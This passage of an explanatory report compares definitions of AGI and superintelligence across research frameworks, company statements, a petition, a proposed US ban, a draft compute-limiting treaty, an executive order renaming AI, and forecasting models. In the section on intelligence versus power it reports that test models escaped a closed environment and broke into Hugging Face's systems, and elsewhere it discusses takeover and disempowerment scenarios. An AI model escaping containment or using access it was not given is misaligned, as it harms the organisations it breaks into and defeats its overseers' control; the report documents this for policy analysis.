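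The two recent frameworks treat memory differently. Many AI products make up for poor memory by keeping a long record of the conversation in view or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including any built-in tools, though they concede that this is like calling a person more intelligent because they own a calculator. A chatbot that relies on a searchable database might therefore pass a memory test in the second framework but fail it in the first.

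### One system under five definitions

Suppose a system outperforms every living person at every task in nine domains but does worse than the median person in the tenth, hearing. It often misjudges a speaker's tone and can't keep a beat. To simplify the comparison, assume that every definition uses the same ten domains, with 100 tasks in each.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Is it a superintelligence? |
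|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Yes, because it beats everyone at 900 of the 1,000 tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | No, because it doesn't win at virtually all tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | No stated threshold, but it has a significant weakness | No stated threshold |
| Chojecki | No, because one family is below the level of human professionals | No, because coverage is at most 0.9 |
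| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because it scores between 90 and 100 points | Probably not |

Morris and colleagues would class the system as a superintelligence because their definition uses the word "most". Hendrycks and colleagues would not even call it AGI, because they require full marks. The final answer is "probably not" because Hendrycks and colleagues keep Bostrom's wording for superintelligence, "virtually all domains of interest", and nobody has decided whether nine out of ten is enough.

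Even in the nine strong domains, the system hasn't yet met the standards of Genewein and colleagues or Chojecki, because it beats every individual but both standards require it to beat groups. An AI slightly better than the best structural engineer alive might still do worse than a good engineering firm.

If the weak domain is long-term memory instead of hearing, the count is still 900 tasks out of 1,000, but Morris and colleagues might change their verdict. They require a general system to learn new skills, and a system that forgets everything overnight can't keep any. They might then class it as narrow AI despite its extreme breadth, an awkward result of having only two grades of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five grades, which would at least allow an intermediate answer.

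A system's coverage score also depends on how the definition divides up thinking. If Chojecki's testers used 20 families of equal size and the system failed only one, its coverage would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 and reach his stated minimum, but it would still fail the requirement to pass in every family.

Denying that such a system is AGI because of one weakness has a practical justification. People with a weakness can pass a task to a colleague who doesn't share it, while every copy of an AI model has the same gap. The strict rule may still seem harsh, since most people have several weaknesses. If scores in the ten domains were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human scores are related, so the true share is higher, but it is surely a small minority. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 points describes someone who has mastered every tested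 area, which goes well beyond having a college degree.

The example also simplifies jaggedness, because real systems are uneven within a domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, and users could not easily tell which were which. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and uses a small artificial task to study what causes the unevenness. A network had to learn one skill that depended on another, and it learned the underlying skill unevenly. This explained some, but not all, of its failures at the dependent skill. If large models learn similarly, a model could have a high average score in a domain and still have gaps that no short test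 would find.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When asked whether Astra marked AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model", and left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

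News outlets summarised this differently. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman thought Astra qualified as AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, stressed that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI. Both reports are accurate, but a reader who saw only one headline could easily have misunderstood the company's position.

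OpenAI made a much firmer statement about computer security than about AGI. Its safety framework defines a "critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company said Astra was its first model to reach that level, delayed the release for more safety tests, and restricted the strongest security abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It had written down the threshold and what should happen if a model crossed it. For AGI, it had only its charter's description of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and its president's personal opinion.

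The evidence from the launch can't settle whether Astra meets that definition. Fried lists demonstrations in which Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return, and says it helped to improve a result about gaps between prime numbers. These are impressive and varied, and they make Brockman's view reasonable. But testing a claim about "most economically valuable work" requires a list of the work people are paid for and a comparison across more than half of it, which nobody presented. Fried added that it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such jobs in the real world without critical errors.

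Under the other definitions Astra's status varies:

- It has a good case for the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues, which requires median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks.
- The ten-domain score requires 100 points, and one gap in memory would be enough to deny it the title.
- Metaculus's question about general AI requires a system to assemble a model car, among other things, and an executive's opinion doesn't count toward resolving it.

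Brockman's claim resembled one that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made in 2023. They argued that the chatbots of that year were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are often wrong. Three years later the models were far more reliable, but the dispute was still about how reliable a model must be to count as AGI.

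Nobody at the launch claimed that Astra was a superintelligence, but the disagreement affects forecasts of superintelligence because many of them count from AGI. In 2023 the Metaculus community estimated that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 42.6 months. Someone who accepted that estimate would expect superintelligence in early 2030 if they considered Astra the first weakly general AI, but would have no date to count from if they thought it fell short.

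### Should the target be general at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to measuring AI against a general human intelligence. They argue that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. They say people call him good at chess because other people are worse. In their view, evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving around and planning, and poor at much else.

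Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to be achievable, consistent with its own terms and measurable, and they find that each popular definition fails at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues calls a human range of abilities "general", which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction. To apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, testers would have to compare machines with people on an ever-growing list of jobs.

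Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so a person with a normal lifespan and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

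This answer is correct about possible problems, but it is a weak objection to the definitions in use, because most possible problems interest no one. Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues consider only tasks that people do or care about, so "general" need only mean "broad by human standards". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word. They reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, since it could lead engineers to imitate people when machines could do better by working differently. That is a good argument for choosing another name, but a weaker one for rejecting the thresholds.

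They also argue, much as Kelly did, that specialists will always outperform generalists. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over more and more tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if learning one task never helped with another, but text prediction is a clear counterexample because it teaches a model grammar, facts and programming together.

Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. The test is how quickly a system learns a new task, regardless of its initial skill. The system that is superb in nine domains and weak at hearing could qualify if it became better than people at hearing after a week's practice. If its weakness were long-term memory, it probably couldn't qualify, because it would not retain what it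 practised.

The new definition has no threshold either, though speed of learning is worth measuring and the older definitions neglect it. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how fast a system must learn, and "anything important" needs a list of tasks as much as "most economically valuable work" does. People who disagree about whether writing poetry is important would disagree about whether a system that can't write it meets the definition. In one respect the standard is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, since the system must be able to exceed humans at everything on the list, not just match them.

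### Intelligence or power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think debates about superintelligence focus on intelligence when what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change the world. Intelligence is only one source of power. People today can do far more than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago with much the same brains, because they have better technology. AI is part of that technology, so it can make people more powerful too. A machine that beat everyone on a cognitive test would gain little power if people didn't give it control over anything important.

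They therefore expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously. As they summarize it, AGI's effects might be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and it might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

The argument exposes a gap in the measurable definitions, which all compare a machine with people who have limited tools. In practice, the machine will also compete with people who use other machines. The rejected "human obsolescence" test comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor care about, because it depends on whether people with AI can still do something that AI can't do alone. As long as they can, human work remains valuable even if the machine outperforms unaided people at everything.

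The separation between ability and power is less secure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Fried recalls in her report on Astra. Nobody had given the models access to those systems; they got in because they were good at computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary safeguards, which better engineering can fix. But as a system becomes harder to contain, its power depends more on its abilities and less on what people choose to allow.

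A threshold based on power would also be harder to forecast than one based on test scores, because forecasters would have to predict laws, business decisions and public trust as well as the technology. Two countries with the same AI system could cross the threshold ten years apart if one was slower to let it run hospitals and electricity grids. Morris and colleagues excluded deployment from their definition for this reason.

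## Superintelligence in company plans, petitions and law

Since 2023, several of the largest AI companies have made superintelligence their stated goal, tens of thousands of people have asked governments to prohibit it, and the US government has adopted the term as its official name for all AI. Their definitions range from one that covers only systems able to destroy humanity to one broad enough to include spam filters.

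### Company plans

In February 2015, the year after Bostrom's book came out, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that December. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes his warning alongside similar ones from other industry leaders.

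In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". They described superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They also thought AI could conceivably exceed experts in most domains within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This second description is looser than Bostrom's, because a million copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer might match a corporation's output. The post proposed an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee any project above some level of capability or computing power, but it didn't give a number for that level.

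In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a "superalignment" team, to which OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. They said they chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. The team first aimed to build a roughly human-level AI researcher that could help make stronger systems safe. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men left.

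A month later Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product". Their announcement defined neither "safe" nor "superintelligence", so outsiders cannot tell when the product is finished.

Altman's essays use "superintelligence" in several senses. In September 2024 he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean March 2030 (2,000 days) or mid-2038 (5,000 days). In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", but he did not specify that sense. By June he was calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company, and he wrote that in some big sense ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. That claim is defensible if power means the total effect on hundreds of millions of users, but by that measure a search engine is also more powerful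 than any human.

Two other companies added an adjective to "superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, a month after he had set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He contrasted this with a superintelligence directed centrally toward automating all valuable work. "Personal" describes who controls the system and what it is for, but not how capable it is. Zuckerberg's examples, such as helping people pursue their goals and be better friends, don't obviously need a machine that outperforms every human.

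Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", which its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman introduced in November 2025, changes the threshold for what counts as superintelligence. He described systems that stay within limits, serve people and tend to specialise in a domain such as medicine. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor and did nothing else would be narrow AI under every definition from Good's onwards. The limits may well make such a system safer, but Microsoft could achieve humanist superintelligence without building anything that Bostrom would call a superintelligence.

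Meta has since moved towards the older usage. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Nobody knows how to measure "1000x smarter", but "every field" is as strict as Good's definition and hard to reconcile with a product for everyone.

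The companies' promises to halt development depend on whether a system is safe, not on whether it is superintelligent. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cites three such promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not operate a system safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the press release, none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests, though delaying a release is a much smaller step than halting development.

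### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a petition, the Statement on Superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that many leading companies aim to build it within the coming decade. This definition is very close to Bostrom's from 1998, since both require AI to outperform every human by a wide margin but allow for a few exceptions among tasks.

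The signatories call for a prohibition on developing such systems. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a proposed American ban on new AI data centres. The ban could be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

The institute's 2023 letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a product already on sale. The Statement covers only systems that don't exist, so people could sign it without objecting to any AI that they or their employers used. That probably helped it attract an unusually mixed group. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the signatories include Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; and Prince Harry.

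The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but neither they nor the head of Meta signed the new one, which calls for a ban on what several of these companies say they are building.

The Statement sets no threshold for either condition for lifting the ban, so people can sign it whether they expect the ban to last five years or want it to last forever. Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Researchers had no consensus on safety then, but the Statement doesn't specify how far that 38% would have to fall for there to be one.

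Deciding when developers must stop is harder. They improve their models in steps, and nobody can reliably predict what the next one will be able to do. A company could intend each new model to be only somewhat better than the last and still build a superintelligence. To enforce the Statement, a government would need a rule that applies before that point, to something it can observe.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

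On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

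The summary defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

- It shows, or somebody could easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition covers AGI as well as superintelligence, because a system that only equals people qualifies. It is looser than most definitions of AGI in one respect, since "a broad range" of tasks could be much less than half, while Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. The summary also doesn't specify which humans a system must equal. If they are average adults, models already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, probably qualify and would be permanently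 banned under a literal reading, because they can draft contracts, write software and solve competition mathematics, which an average adult can't.

The clause about easy modification extends the definition further. If a model excelled at everything except hearing, and a programmer could connect it to a good speech transcription program in an afternoon, a regulator could treat the model as if it already had the missing ability. This prevents a developer from evading the definition by leaving out one component until after an inspection, but it also makes a company answerable for what other people could do with its product.

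Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, and reporters described a higher threshold. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story based on an advance copy, refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one that could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". If the bill dropped "match", the first definition would not cover a system exactly at human level. But the reporters may have shortened the phrase, as Sanders's office did on 3 September. Its press release referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence" but linked to the summary that says "match or exceed".

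The choice between "equal" and "exceed" in a definition matters less than it seems, because almost any system that equals people at everything will exceed them at something. Neither verb specifies how many tasks count or which humans are the comparison, and whether a jagged model (one much better at some tasks than others) "exceeds human cognitive ability" depends on both.

According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Inspectors could test for these abilities much more easily than for superintelligence, and years earlier. But the bill would need very careful drafting, because a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover Pluribus, the program that beat professional poker players in 2019 partly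 by bluffing.

An earlier American bill defined superintelligence in similar words but for a different purpose. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing programme. One of its aims, according to the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Its definition also includes systems that only match human performance, but they must do so across most domains. They must also be able to work independently for long periods in open-ended settings, and have the potential to change themselves in ways that could escape human control. Because a system must meet all three conditions, the category is much smaller than Sanders and Casar's, which joins its conditions with "or", although the earlier bill would only require tests.

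Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders-Casar bill, ABC News reports, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the bill and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. As the summary is worded, however, the bill might rule out some of the systems most likely to produce them.

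### A draft treaty that counts computation

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft international agreement in November 2025. They present it as one form the Statement's prohibition could take. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

The paper uses two definitions of superintelligence. Its introduction describes it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while its draft agreement defines it as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that was brilliant at planning, hacking and biology but wrote dull poetry would fail the first definition and might meet the second. The second is better for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, because an AI could threaten humanity without surpassing humans at every task.

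The definition by danger is very hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Inspectors could test separately whether a system can break into well-defended networks, design a virus or avoid being shut down, but they would have to guess how these abilities combine. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the world around it. An AI that could cripple every power grid in 2026 might not be able to ten years later, if engineers had fixed the weaknesses it relied on. The second definition in the Sanders-Casar summary has the same problem, and the word "undermining", applied to a government, makes it even vaguer.

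Scher and colleagues get around this by regulating the computation that developers use for training, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, would have needed approval under the draft treaty. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the draft's estimate, which is four times the limit, yet nobody considers it a superintelligence. The treaty would therefore prohibit new models of a kind that many companies have already trained, though people could keep using the existing ones.

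Inspectors can check these limits because training at this scale needs thousands of expensive chips. The draft bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could do unregulated work quickly, but training a forbidden model in secret would take years or require many more chips, which are easier to find.

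But the computation needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and come within the limit. They therefore want to ban research into better algorithms too. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

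Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft, countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. They respond to the surveillance concern by arguing that a privately built superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and controllable, but weaker if it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might not come for a generation. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

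### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under its main clause, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch is to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms and "will not acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting. The rule covers letters, press releases, websites, reports and policy documents.

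The White House justified the order by saying that current systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Trump had also told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order cites no other consultation.

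The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing statute already calls artificial intelligence. As Giella quotes it, the statute covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people set. The definition doesn't compare the system with humans, so programs that predict rain or recommend films qualify. Under this definition, the United States has had Super Intelligence for decades. A forecasting question that depended on the government announcing superintelligence could have resolved the day the order was issued.

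The legal effects are small. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, but warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international technical standards. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that only sometimes refer to the same systems.

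The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, a 60-day period, ending on 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress, along with any changes to the statute on AI. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old statute to explain the term. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, because the order requires him to send his proposal to the president but doesn't require him to publish it.

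Agencies adopted the new term unevenly. On 2 October, according to Inside the Suits, the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October its title was SI.gov and the page no longer used "AI". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a project under the old name the day after the order, while immigration officials asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention centres. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, as researchers spell the older concept. In December, Giella found that a State Department page called one programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down. Six of twelve research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names.

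None of this necessarily breaks the order, which sets no date for the switch and exempts documents already issued. But Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on 27 October he promised to ban the term from all relevant documents.

The day after Trump signed, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage is much closer to Bostrom's than Trump's is.

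Politicians now use "superintelligence" in both senses. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and in early December Sanders again called for a ban on superintelligence. They disagree about how to regulate AI, but these two statements don't contradict each other, because the two men are using the word in different senses. Voters who hear only the slogans could easily think Sanders wants to ban AI weather forecasts, which he has not proposed.

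### How broad should a legal definition be?

The table applies each definition to five systems. The Statement and the Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit a system that meets their definitions, the treaty aims to prevent anyone from building one that meets its definition, and the executive order only gives such a system a name.

| System | Statement | Sanders-Casar summary | Draft treaty's definition | US order |
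|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes |
| Matches the median person at most cognitive tasks | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Beats everyone in nine domains of ten, weak at hearing | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the nine | Yes |
| Could destroy humanity through planning, hacking and biology, average at the rest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a serious gap in the Statement's definition. A system could be catastrophic without outperforming people at essentially everything, and a ban that applied only once it did so would come too late. The treaty's definition covers the system in that row, but officials might not learn that it applied until the system had acted. The Sanders-Casar summary also covers it, along with a great deal that is harmless.

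The best argument for a broad definition is that a government can enforce it early. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained such a model, controlling it also means controlling every computer that could run a copy. A model that can do AI research could help its owner find more efficient methods and so get around limits on chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before AGI of that kind exists, even though their concern is superintelligence. A country that stops too soon can start again, but going too far could be irreversible.

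Stopping too soon still has drawbacks. A human-level system could speed up the search for new medicines, and without it, people those medicines would have saved would die. A broad ban also forbids systems that their owners can control. And if only one country adopts a ban, it may not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements, but their domestic ban would take effect without one.

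Vagueness is a separate problem, and it affects broad definitions most. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would want to know how many domains make "a broad range" and whether the humans are average adults or experts. Research definitions published since 2023 could supply some of this detail. For example, a statute might cover only systems that beat the median adult in all ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues, once good tests existed for each. Until then, a limit on computation is the only one of these rules that a company can check that it is following before it starts training.

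Sanders and Casar could use two definitions of superintelligence, because their bill already contains two powers, a temporary pause followed by a review and a permanent ban. The pause and review can apply to a broad class of advanced systems, since mistakes there are easier to reverse. The ban could use a much stricter definition, such as performance above all humans in virtually every domain, together with the clause about disempowering humanity. An AI system that matched human medical researchers would then need a licence, and nobody would go to prison for building one with permission. This arrangement would keep most of the early warning that a broad definition offers, although the disempowerment clause would remain as hard to test as it is now.

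## Forecasts of superintelligence from 2024 to December 2026

Before ChatGPT, survey researchers asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, but not when superintelligence itself would arrive. From 2024 a few forecasters published dates for superintelligence and the steps leading to it. They moved their dates later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026. In November 2026 the best-known group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Some commentators call such a system superintelligent, though most definitions require it to do considerably better than the experts.

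### Aschenbrenner's essays and *AI 2027*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together these gave a gain of roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2027. He compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil, and expected another jump of about that size by 2027.

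In the second step of his argument, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, because companies could run millions of copies of an automated researcher, which might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. This argument adds numbers to Good's intelligence explosion, and it still needs Chalmers's assumption that returns to research do not diminish too quickly. The comparison with schoolchildren is also loose, because a system that is much better at some tasks than others has no single mental age.

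*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar sequence of events as a detailed story. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, summarises the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI nearly automates coding in early 2027, China steals the leading American company's model, and AI-run research then produces superintelligence within about a year. Lifland defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other, the company slows down slightly and survives, partly by luck.

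The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the most likely year (the mode) for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians were later. Many readers took the title to mean that it would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

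### How the AI Futures model works

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model on December 31, 2025. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term AGI and forecasts more precise milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
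| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

If the median professional scores 50 on some scale and the best human scores 70, a TED-AI needs 70 and an ASI needs 110. Unlike most other definitions, this one replaces "far surpasses" with a number, though most tasks still lack a scale for measuring it.

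The first stage of the model estimates when AI will automate coding. It uses a measurement by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds each AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that the system completes 50% (or 80%) of the time. The AI Futures team extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think an automated coder would need, and adjusts for future growth in chips, staff and automation.

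Coding speed alone doesn't automate research, because a project has a limited number of chips for running experiments. The second stage therefore forecasts "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third stage, recursive self-improvement, begins once AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Better taste then gets more out of each experiment, which produces AI with better taste.

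Whether this loop becomes an explosion depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before, so if the first took six months, ten would take 19 months. In the median case of the new model, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and ten would take 13 years from the same starting point. The full model also adds chips over time, so its explosions run faster than this example. In 38% of the team's simulations, improvements in taste alone made successive doublings faster.

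The team says only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. For example, nobody has observed an automated coder, so the time horizon it would need is a matter of opinion. The team also calls its translation from research skill to general ability very rough. Every date for TED-AI and ASI depends on that translation, so the forecasts of superintelligence are less well supported than the forecasts of automated coding.

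Forecasters then adjust the result by hand. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. He gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

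### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*. Most of the delay came from corrections to the model rather than disappointing AI progress. In a comparison where the delay was five years, about two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Lower projections for chips and staff added about a year, and counting the chips needed for experiments added about another. Revised estimates of other inputs accounted for the rest.

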